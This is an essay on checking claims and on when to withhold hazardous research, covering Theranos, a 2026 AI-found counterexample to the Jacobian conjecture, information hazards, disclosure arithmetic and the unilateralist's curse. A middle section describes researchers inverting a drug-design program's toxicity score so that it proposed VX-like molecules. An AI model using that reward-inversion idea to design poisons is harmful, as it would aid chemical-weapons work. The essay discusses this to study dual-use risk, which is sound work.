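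Theranos therefore had internal checks of a sort, because its employees could see the results, but the people whose claims they were checking could ignore the employees. Williamson was also an employee checking a colleague, but unlike Theranos, which gained a great deal by selling tests that did not work, GCHQ had nothing to gain from believing in a faulty cipher.

Outsiders could check Theranos's blood tests without seeing inside its machine. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai sent 60 healthy adults to have their blood tested by Theranos and by two conventional companies. They reported in 2016 that Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the others. Any company with a trade secret could invite such a comparison, because it shows how well a product works without exposing the secret. Theranos's failure to publish such comparisons was therefore more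 suspicious than its silence about the machinery.

Salon similarly suggests that AI companies could let outsiders test their systems in a way that prevents copying. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-3, an early language model. When asked whether the New York Giants or the Brooklyn Dodgers were more likely to win the World Cup, GPT-3 answered the Giants because of their home advantage, although both are defunct baseball teams. Google allowed no such tests of its own model, LaMDA, and the article infers that LaMDA was probably less capable than Google implied. This inference is weak, because secrecy counts against a claim only to the extent that someone with a good result would have revealed it. GCHQ also refused to show its work, which was excellent.

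### A counterexample in a social media post

Theranos made claims that outsiders could not easily check. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939, was false. He had no paper or preprint, and no referee had seen the result. But outsiders could check his claim because the post included a counterexample, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

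The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that move points around using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map keeps neighbouring points apart. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. To refute it, someone had to find a map that satisfies this condition and still sends two distant points to the same place. Similarly, on a flat plan of a spiral car park ramp, cars close together on the ramp have separate positions, but cars on different levels can share one.

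Alpöge's map takes three numbers and returns three:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this with school arithmetic. At the second point, for example, the last of the three outputs is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The other half of the check, that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes more algebra, but a computer can do it almost instantly. Alpöge supplied links to an online calculator, according to Hammersley's *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* (2026).

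The result is secure. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, in an entry dated 20 July. They also confirmed that it gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that someone had checked it in Lean, another such program, by the time he woke up the next morning. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

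Peer review would have added almost nothing to Alpöge's result, because anyone can test his formula. Errors are harder to find in a long argument, even one by a famous author. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two eminent mathematicians of the last century, had both claimed to prove the conjecture with arguments that contained subtle errors. If Alpöge had posted only the sentence announcing the result, however, readers would have been in nearly the same position as Theranos's customers, with only his reputation to go on.

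#### What the post left out

Alpöge's post showed that the conjecture was false but not why. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to him, told Roytburg that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes another mathematician, Andrew Blumberg, as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing".

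Readers worked out much of the explanation within days. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the determinant could have had more than a thousand non-constant terms, all of which vanish. He then gave a geometric explanation that makes this look less miraculous. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, it stays clear which root came from which after a small change to the pair. The multiplication can therefore be reversed near any such pair, but not overall, as a counterexample requires. Restricting it to a suitable three-dimensional slice gives essentially Alpöge's map.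 Tao admitted that he had no fully satisfying geometric reason why that slice can be straightened into ordinary three-dimensional space.

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how anyone could have found the example without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he starts from the fact that no output of a reversible polynomial map can be factorised, so he looks for a map with a constant determinant and one output that can be, x + x²y + x³z. He makes the simplest choice at each step, solves for the remaining constants, and gets Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the variables. The derivation is elementary, but it does not show that mathematicians were close to finding the example, because he already knew that one existed and roughly what it looked like.

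How the model found the map is still mostly unpublished. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) discloses only, in a footnote, that the prompt included encouragement along the lines of "keep going". The missing details matter to anyone studying how AI models do mathematics, but they don't affect whether the conjecture is false. Mathematicians have never had to report the false starts and lucky guesses that led them to a proof.

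Other researchers also built on the result, whereas GCHQ's discoveries were unavailable to outside researchers for 27 years. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that an infinite family of counterexamples appeared on 20 July and a geometric explanation on 23 July, and he constructs examples that send arbitrarily many points to the same place. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how its author told a different AI model that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved, asked whether a related conjecture might also be false, and got a counterexample.

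#### Whether the form of publication matters

A social media post is a poor archive because its author or the company that runs the site can delete it. *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (November 2026) still cites the announcement on X as the source of the counterexample. The formula is safe because it now appears in several papers and in Isabelle's public archive of proofs. But that happened because the post was famous; Hammersley counted over 39 million views by 27 July. A minor result announced the same way might have been lost.

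Credit suffers too. In September 2026, 25 leading mathematicians complained in an open letter that AI laboratories often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work (Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the letter at length). The letter is about announcements in general, and the Jacobian result is a mild example, since Alpöge thanked Mathew and named the model. Still, when a formula has no references, other people have to work out which earlier ideas it draws on.

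The form of an announcement matters much more when the result is slow to check. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the lower bound on the proportion of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. A one-line post would have given other mathematicians almost no reason to believe this, because nobody can confirm it by substituting numbers into a formula. The company therefore released a paper, a shorter note for experts and a proof in Lean. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper.

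### Check, audience and record

An independent check is what makes a result worth believing. Theranos had a large audience, including admiring journalists, and its laboratory kept records, but its claims were false. Cocks had almost no audience, but he was right, and his colleagues had good reason to think so after Williamson tried to refute him and failed. An audience without a check can make a false claim more convincing, because each admirer takes the others' confidence as evidence.

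An audience mostly determines how much other people can do with a result, which is why LeCun's slogan works best as a claim about shared science. But an audience also affects confidence in a result that can't be checked quickly. One competent person can verify the Jacobian counterexample in an afternoon, and further checks add very little. The security of RSA has no such test, so confidence in it grows with every serious attack that fails. One trusted reviewer can therefore replace the public when a result like the counterexample is kept secret, but a few reviewers with security clearances are a poor substitute when the claim is that a system like RSA is secure.

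A permanent record lets people check a claim later, as they did with IBM's tables, and lets historians credit people like Ellis who could not ask for credit at the time. It does not make the claim true or bring it to anyone's attention. Research needs the record from the beginning, but testing and publicity can come later. If Cocks wrote his scheme down the next morning, it was research before Williamson tested it and long before the public heard of it.

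## When publishing a result does more harm than good

Cocks's unpublished scheme was research, but whether GCHQ was right to keep it secret depends on what other people would have done with it. Most research is useless to anyone with bad intentions, and some results that sound alarming help people prevent harm more than they help people cause it. Knowing exactly what a publication reveals helps to distinguish these results from the dangerous ones.

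### From a recipe to a title

The term "information hazard" covers much more than instructions for causing harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists more than thirty kinds, some as minor as having a film's ending spoiled. Four of them matter most for research.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the combination of a bicycle lock, whereas an idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A pupil who hears that someone got free crisps out of the school vending machine has learned no method but now has a reason to keep trying. Bostrom points out that a well-prepared reader may need only the idea, and that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to repeat it.

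An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. For example, passers-by can sometimes see a homeowner take a spare key from under a flowerpot. If a neighbour mentions this in the street's newsletter, more people will look under the pot. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, sometimes without noticing. Bostrom includes bad role models (such as a popular teacher who cycles without a helmet) and a firm's way of organising its work, which a rival can imitate. Even a harmless study can be a template if it shows how a small team can search systematically for weaknesses.

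An editor can remove a data hazard by cutting the data, and the paper is often still worth publishing. An idea hazard is much harder to remove, because the idea is usually the finding. A paper can pose an attention hazard even if it contains nothing secret.

A paper's title alone can do harm. Imagine a paper called "Opening the Acme 200 bicycle lock with a magnet". Even if the journal printed only the title, a thief would learn that someone can open this lock, and roughly how. Suppose he could think of twenty kinds of tool, only one of which worked, and needed a week to test each. Testing them in random order would take him ten and a half weeks on average, and the title cuts this to one. It may save him even more time, because a thief who doubts that any tool works will probably never begin.

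News of the Jacobian counterexample had a harmless effect of this kind, because van den Essen and others learned from it that there was something to find. Google's announcement may have spurred Schrottenloher in the same way.

Secrecy can attract attention as well. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example of how censorship backfires is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls it rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. So a scientist who announces that she has found something too dangerous to publish can draw attention to it even if she withholds the details. This conflicts with the demand that people who withhold results say so and explain why. Her best course is probably to explain vaguely in public and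 precisely to someone she trusts.

Bostrom's list does not include recommendations. He does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, and he thinks the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it.

### Attackers and defenders

Deciding whether to publish a hazardous result requires comparing the harm publication could do with the harm it could prevent. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for this comparison. Shevlane and Dafoe borrow the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and use it to compare how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers and defenders. They count only deliberate misuse and protection against it. Openness also has other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a result could help attackers more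 than defenders and still be worth publishing.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have found the knowledge themselves or heard it from other attackers. They also gain little if they cannot use it, which is more likely when the paper supplies one part of a long and expensive project than when it contains everything they need. The people who gain most are therefore in the middle, able to apply the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". For example, a manual for picking a difficult lock may be most useful to a fairly skilled burglar, because a master locksmith does not need it and a beginner cannot follow it.

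The zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, while finished software helps people who could never have written it. A trained AI model also helps people who could not afford the computing power to train one. Researchers who publish the insight without the software can avoid helping the least capable attackers, at least until somebody recreates the software. AI may also be widening the zone to include less skilled people, as the study of novices in biology mentioned earlier suggests.

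Biologists and those who study them disagree about how much skill a reader needs to reproduce published work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it at the bench rather than from papers. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* examines the claim that synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, is "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". It traces this claim to the way prominent synthetic biologists promoted their field. Scientists promoting a field have reason to say it will soon be easy, so their promises are weak evidence of what a stranger could do with a paper today.

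Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. A bank that publishes how its software spots forged signatures lets forgers practise against it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a program that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news articles and to detect them. After the detector removed the fakes it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

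Defenders, like attackers, gain nothing from being told what they would have known anyway. A warning is most useful when a system has thousands of possible weak points and nobody knows which is broken, and least useful when a technology has one obvious misuse. The value of a new warning also depends on how many people will then look for a fix, whether a good one exists, and whether it will reach everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but changing the locks in the world's office buildings would take years, and many owners would not bother.

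Locksmiths called the computer scientist Matt Blaze irresponsible in 2003, when he published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He came from computer security, where people expect researchers to publish flaws. Blaze wrote that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, the locksmiths had a point, because the fix was expensive and would spread slowly. In Blaze's favour, some people in the trade had known of the weakness for years, so burglars may have learned less from his paper than building managers did.

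Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the common argument that publishing a paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. If ten groups are close to a dangerous result, all ten can make this argument, and the result comes out even if each of them would have preferred that nobody publish it. Researchers should therefore ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for a field that can agree on a rule and keep to it, but it is less helpful to a researcher who knows that a rival has already sent the same result to a journal, since withholding her paper would delay publication by a few weeks at most.

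### What a fix is worth

An invented example with round numbers shows how much depends on whether a fix exists. A researcher finds a flaw in some widely used software. The maker needs 90 days to fix it, counting from the day it hears of the flaw. Attackers do $1 million of damage a day for as long as they know about the flaw and no fix exists. The researcher can publish at once, tell the maker first and publish after the fix, or say nothing. The damage depends on when attackers would find the flaw without her help:

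| | Never | On day 60 | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | $90m | $90m | $90m |
| Tell the maker first | $0 | $30m | $0 |
| Say nothing | $0 | at least $90m | at least $90m |

Immediate publication always causes $90 million in damage (90 days at $1 million a day), because attackers read the paper on the same day as the maker. If the researcher tells the maker first, attackers can do damage only if they rediscover the flaw before day 90. Suppose the chance of this is 10 percent and every day is equally likely. Attackers who rediscover the flaw would then have 45 days on average to exploit it, so the expected damage is 0.1 × $45 million, or $4.5 million.

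If the researcher tells no one about the flaw, it does no damage until attackers find it, but the maker will not have started on a fix by then and will still need 90 days. If attackers use the flaw for a while before anyone notices, the damage will be more than $90 million.

In this model, telling the maker first is never worse than the alternatives, as long as the maker acts on the warning and does not leak it. This is the basic argument for coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Silence can still be better than immediate publication. If there is a 50 percent chance that attackers will ever find the flaw, and they would use it unnoticed for 60 days, silence costs an average of $75 million (0.5 × $150 million).

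Users also take time to install a fix. Suppose half of them wait until day 180, and attackers who know of the flaw can do $500,000 of damage a day to those users until then. Publishing the details on day 90 would then cost $45 million. The researcher could wait longer, but attackers can compare the repaired software with the old version to see what changed, so the fix itself creates an attention hazard.

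If no fix exists, the damage of $1 million a day begins when attackers learn of the result and never stops. Warning someone before publication achieves nothing, because nobody can repair the flaw. Withholding the result postpones the damage until someone else finds it, but also forgoes the benefits of publication. If those benefits are worth *b* million dollars a day, and someone else would publish the result after *t* days, withholding it saves (1 − *b*) × *t* million dollars. With benefits of $200,000 a day and a year until rediscovery, the saving is 0.8 × 365, or $292 million. With benefits of $1.5 million a day, withholding the result for a year would instead cost $182.5 million.

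Without a fix, the date of rediscovery affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better. In this model, the gain from withholding a result that will come out within a year anyway is limited to one year's worth, but that may be a great deal if the danger is serious. Early rediscovery therefore doesn't make withholding pointless, although people often argue that it does.

Researchers can rarely be sure that no fix will ever exist. If publication would lead other scientists to a fix in three years, the result is like a software flaw that takes much longer to repair, and withholding it only postpones three years of damage. It would be better to share the result confidentially with the people who could find a fix, so that they can start work. This is practical if a few laboratories have the necessary skills, but not if nobody knows where the idea for a fix will come from.

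### Why software and biology differ

The model with a fix describes ordinary software flaws fairly well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically over the internet. Attackers are also likely to find such flaws themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe think that there is a constant supply of them and that finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Secrecy therefore delays attackers only briefly, while disclosure gives defenders information they can use. Some software weaknesses take longer to fix, however. Cryptocurrency users, for example, cannot all move to new cryptography in 90 days.

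Many people think much of biology has no easy fix for the dangers that published research can create. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of research that offers insight into making a new virus. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of work. Even when a vaccine is possible, it needs months or years of testing, and then a large part of the world's population has to accept it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, since a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter.

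This is too sweeping as a description of biology in general. Shevlane and Dafoe confine their claim to a subset of viruses and accept that a treatment available within a reasonable time could favour publication. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Bostrom gives a deadly pathogen's genetic sequence as an example of a data hazard, but vaccine designers started work on this one within days, and attackers gained little because the virus was already spreading. The decision is harder when the danger does not yet exist outside a laboratory, as in the dispute that began in 2011 over altered H5N1 bird flu viruses.

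Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security, notably in the 2019 debate over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They doubted that these arguments applied to AI, since AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in "a significant fraction of cases". They based this on examples, not a count of cases, so the size of that fraction is a judgement.

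### A drug-design program that proposed poisons

Two years later, a small American company provided a test case for these questions. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. The company's program normally gives lower scores to molecules it predicts are toxic. For the talk, the researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead.

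In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that passed the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, along with new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, or look into whether anyone could make the new ones. Ekins, the company's chief executive and one of the paper's four authors, explains in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that rediscovering known weapons was enough validation and that he and his colleagues decided to stop there.

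The researchers published the general approach, the number of molecules and the time it took, but withheld the molecules and the details of the method. The journal's referees could see those details in confidence, so someone outside the company could check more than the public can. Ekins says the journal and its referees asked for further cuts, even though the data and software were widely available. After publication, people emailed to ask for the molecules, some perhaps merely out of curiosity, and the company refused.

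The paper by Urbina and colleagues contains no dangerous data, but it gives an attacker the idea of using a drug-design program to design harmful molecules, and it demonstrates that this works on a computer. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) replied that almost everyone who designs drugs by computer already knew this was possible. Urbina and colleagues admitted that it had never occurred to them in decades of such work. Both statements may be partly true. People who want to do harm are more likely to look for harmful uses than people who have spent their careers trying to avoid side effects, so the idea may have surprised attackers less than it surprised the drug designers who received the warning.

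An attacker who had the idea would still be far from having a weapon. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, says past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* notes that AI alone has not produced miracle drugs, partly because many steps separate a promising molecule from a product, and predicts that similar obstacles will slow the development of poisons. Von Csefalvay adds that anyone willing to use chemical weapons already has lethal ones to choose from and no real need for new ones.

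Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that the program's speed could nevertheless hasten the making of weapons. Her view is compatible with the sceptics'. If finding a candidate takes one year of a ten-year project, a program that does it overnight saves a tenth of the time, but the other nine years of work remain. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-design methods, sensibly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but did not show that the new molecules are toxic.

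The defenders in this case were other drug-design companies and governments. Urbina and colleagues proposed waiting lists for powerful tools, access through an owner-controlled online interface, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and more ethics training for students. They also briefed the White House's science office. These measures may have limited reach, because the company can restrict its own program but cannot recall the open-source software and public data that made the experiment easy. Von Csefalvay expected new rules to hinder honest chemists without stopping a determined adversary. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that good intentions and better training are not enough, and that governing such threats requires attention to the social contexts of science.

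Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until someone had shown that the technology readily helps people make weapons. But a more convincing demonstration would also have been more dangerous, so a cautious warning will often seem poorly supported to critics. To prove the sceptics wrong, the researchers would have had to work out how to make the molecules and then test them, and a paper reporting success would have helped attackers much more. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that once the researchers could show a potential threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further".

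Urbina and colleagues were probably right to publish the warning, though its benefits look modest. Withholding the molecules was an easier decision, because readers could understand the warning without them, and a list of untested poisons would have saved work mainly for people who wanted to do harm. The team had less control over the attention the paper received. According to Ekins, the journal released it early by mistake, during a war waged by a country that he says is known for using chemical weapons, and the company learned of its publication from blogs. The alarming headlines that followed may have done more than the paper itself to show would-be poisoners where to look.

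The researchers acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. Some hazards are therefore easier to handle before the work begins. Bostrom notes that one alternative to secrecy is to invest less in making certain discoveries. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes weighing risks against benefits early in the development of AI models for biology, when developers can still change their plans.

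### Facts that are already public

Researchers most often object that the dangerous information is already public. This is often true, and it was true of nearly everything Urbina and colleagues used. But collecting the information takes work, which this objection leaves out. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has to search a vast number of possible methods for the best one, so anyone who picks out the best ones saves him that work.

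In 2010, a website called Please Rob Me showed how compiling public information can create a new risk. Its Dutch developers listed social media posts in which people had said they were not at home. Every post was already public, but the list was new. Like Urbina and colleagues, the developers meant it as a warning, and users could protect themselves immediately by posting less.

*One Study, Two Paths* counts a 2005 paper on the vulnerability of the American milk supply among the most contentious in the history of dual-use research. The paper's authors wanted to show how to protect the supply, but a federal health official called it a road map for terrorists and asked the journal not to print it. The journal published it after a delay of some weeks, partly because its editors found that the sensitive facts were easy to look up. That was a good answer to the worry about releasing data, but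 a weaker one to the worry about drawing attention to the vulnerability, since the paper had selected those facts and combined them in a single argument. A better reason for publishing was that dairies and regulators could act on the paper's advice.

Curators of scientific data face the same problem, because their job is to collect it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes censoring sensitive parts of the datasets that people use to train chemical prediction programs. Censoring wouldn't affect copies already in circulation, but it could make the next, larger collection less convenient for an attacker.

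### Guessed harms and diffuse benefits

Another objection is that nobody can calculate whether publishing a result does more harm than good. An Asimov Press essay borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked whether the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was good or bad. It may have been good if the alarm it caused prevented something worse. The essay concludes that we will never know whether the poison experiment did more good than harm.

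The objection has merit because small probabilities are very hard to estimate. Suppose a misused result could do $10 billion of damage. One expert puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, so the expected damage is $10 million by the first estimate and $10,000 by the second. If publication is worth $1 million, the first expert would advise against publishing and the second would advise publishing, and there may be no evidence that could settle their disagreement before the decision has to be made.

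The researcher still has to decide whether to publish, and publishing rests on a guess as much as withholding does. She can look for a choice that is sensible whichever expert is right. Leaving out the list of molecules was such a choice, because readers lost very little even if the danger was tiny. She can also often find out whether a fix exists, or whether defenders already know of the problem, without estimating the chance of an attack.

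Guesswork leaves room for self-interest. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many people with access to secrets owe their power to that access and so, unsurprisingly, see publication as a threat to security. Scholars have the opposite bias, because they tend to think their own field deserves support. As one remedy, Bostrom considers bringing less prejudiced outsiders into decisions about which areas of knowledge to promote.

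Another objection is that any such weighing undervalues the benefits. A possible attack is easy to picture, but the gains from publication are small and scattered among people nobody can identify in advance. A paper that saves 2,000 researchers a week each saves about 40 years of work, but none of them will tell the journal beforehand that they need it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deliberately leaves out these gains, so anyone who treats its result as final will withhold too much. Bostrom similarly suggests that society may still invest too little in gathering and spreading information, even after allowing for the hazards.

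Some of the scattered benefits of publishing survive when researchers withhold only part of a result, as Google did with its circuits. Withholding does the most damage to the habit of openness. Bostrom warns that people who allow themselves convenient exceptions may weaken the norms of seeking and reporting the truth, a danger he calls a norm hazard. He thinks this type of information hazard is perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry.

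It is reasonable to worry that a good excuse for withholding dangerous results could also be used to withhold embarrassing ones. A drug company with trial results as bad as SmithKline Beecham's could claim that the public would misuse them, and outsiders who had not seen the results would struggle to tell whether the company was being honest.

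## Who decides, and why one publisher is enough

A researcher who rightly judges a result too dangerous to publish can keep it secret only if everyone else who has it does the same. Three other laboratories may have made the same discovery, and if one of them thinks it harmless and publishes it, the result becomes public whatever the others decide.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can take an action alone, and each relies on her own judgement of whether it would do good. The person who most overrates the action is then the most likely to take it. In one of their examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and a player who thinks the coach would rather know in advance spoils the surprise by telling him.

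### The arithmetic

Suppose N groups have a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each group decides independently whether to publish, and has a probability p of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. All N stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each group is right 95 percent of the time, so that p is 0.05, this chance is 5 percent with one group, 40 percent with ten, and 64 percent with twenty.

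In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, the probability p that a group publishes a harmful result depends on how harmful the result is. Each group's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error, and the group publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each group has about a 16 percent chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one of four groups publishes is about 50 percent. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one group publishes is less than 3 percent even with twenty groups. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst for results that are only moderately harmful, or whose harm is very hard to estimate.

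The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If ten groups all rely on the same expert's report, they will all be wrong when the expert is, and the chance of publication stays at 5 percent. If they fall into two camps of five, and each camp shares its mistakes, the chance is just under 10 percent. The chance therefore depends on the number of independent judgements, which may be much smaller than the number of laboratories. But shared errors also remove the benefit of asking for a second opinion, and a field that shares an optimistic outlook may have a much higher p.

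Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite bias. If ten people must all agree before a harmless result can appear, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they will block it 40 percent of the time. The table compares the rules for five groups that judge independently and have a 5 percent chance of error in either direction:

| Rule | A dangerous result gets out | A harmless result stays secret |
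|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 23% | 1 in 3 million |
| The majority decides | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any one may veto | 1 in 3 million | 23% |

A veto may still be the better rule if the danger is grave enough, since wrongly publishing a paper could then do more harm than wrongly suppressing one. But an institution that requires five signatures on every paper should expect to suppress a lot of harmless work.

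### Remedies and their weaknesses

Consulting one another is only a partial remedy for the groups. Pooling their evidence may reveal who has made a mistake, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the groups often do not know of each other, and that a researcher can hardly discuss a dangerous result with a rival without giving some of it away. People also go on disagreeing after hearing the same facts.

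A researcher who cannot consult anyone can instead require a higher estimated value before she publishes. Her decision makes a difference only if everyone else stays silent, so she should ask what publication is probably worth given that all the others who have the result decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where the errors in researchers' estimates are as large as the typical differences in value between results. If only one group has the result, it should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four it should be above 1, which is as large as a typical error. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse therefore affects only people who ignore their own fallibility. This is true in principle, but a researcher usually doesn't know how many other groups have the result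 or how wrong they tend to be, and the calculation requires both.

A researcher can leave the decision to the group while keeping her own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". In their model, even letting the tallest person decide removes most of the harm, because only one person decides. A majority vote does better, since no single eccentric can determine the result. If the group can't hold a vote, each researcher can imagine one and publish only if she thinks most of the others would agree.

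It is less clear who should vote. The people who hold a dangerous result may be unusually keen on it, because those who thought the research reckless never did it. Outsiders would balance them, but Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas note in a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that outsiders would have to learn the secret to judge it. A group that intends to publish regardless can also ignore the vote.

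A common body with settled rules avoids the need to organise a vote each time. In 2003, for example, the editors of a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. National laws can do the same within a country, but each government decides separately, so the unilateralist's curse still applies between states.

The most serious objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history on the whole, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues from that concession. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and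 that the curse may once have offset an excessive respect for authority that has since faded. They also suggest that Ellsberg's imaginary vote should have included the public. This last reply is the most useful, because a majority of insiders can correct one another's random mistakes but judges poorly when they all stand to be embarrassed.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions usually limit the damage. He says a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Dangerous publications often fall into these categories, because no later check can undo the release of a paper once people have read it.

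### Physicists and the chain reaction

Nuclear physicists faced these problems in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had realised in 1933 that one neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could start an explosive chain reaction if each step released more than one new neutron. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In January 1939 he learned in New York that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject until they knew whether a bomb was possible.

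In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was the only other one about to do the crucial experiment. He warned that secrecy might become necessary and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

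The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for withholding it. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. He went along with the group while keeping his own opinion, as Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend. When the French article arrived, however, he concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons. He expected Joliot to change his mind, because Columbia would be able to read the French results without the French seeing Columbia's.

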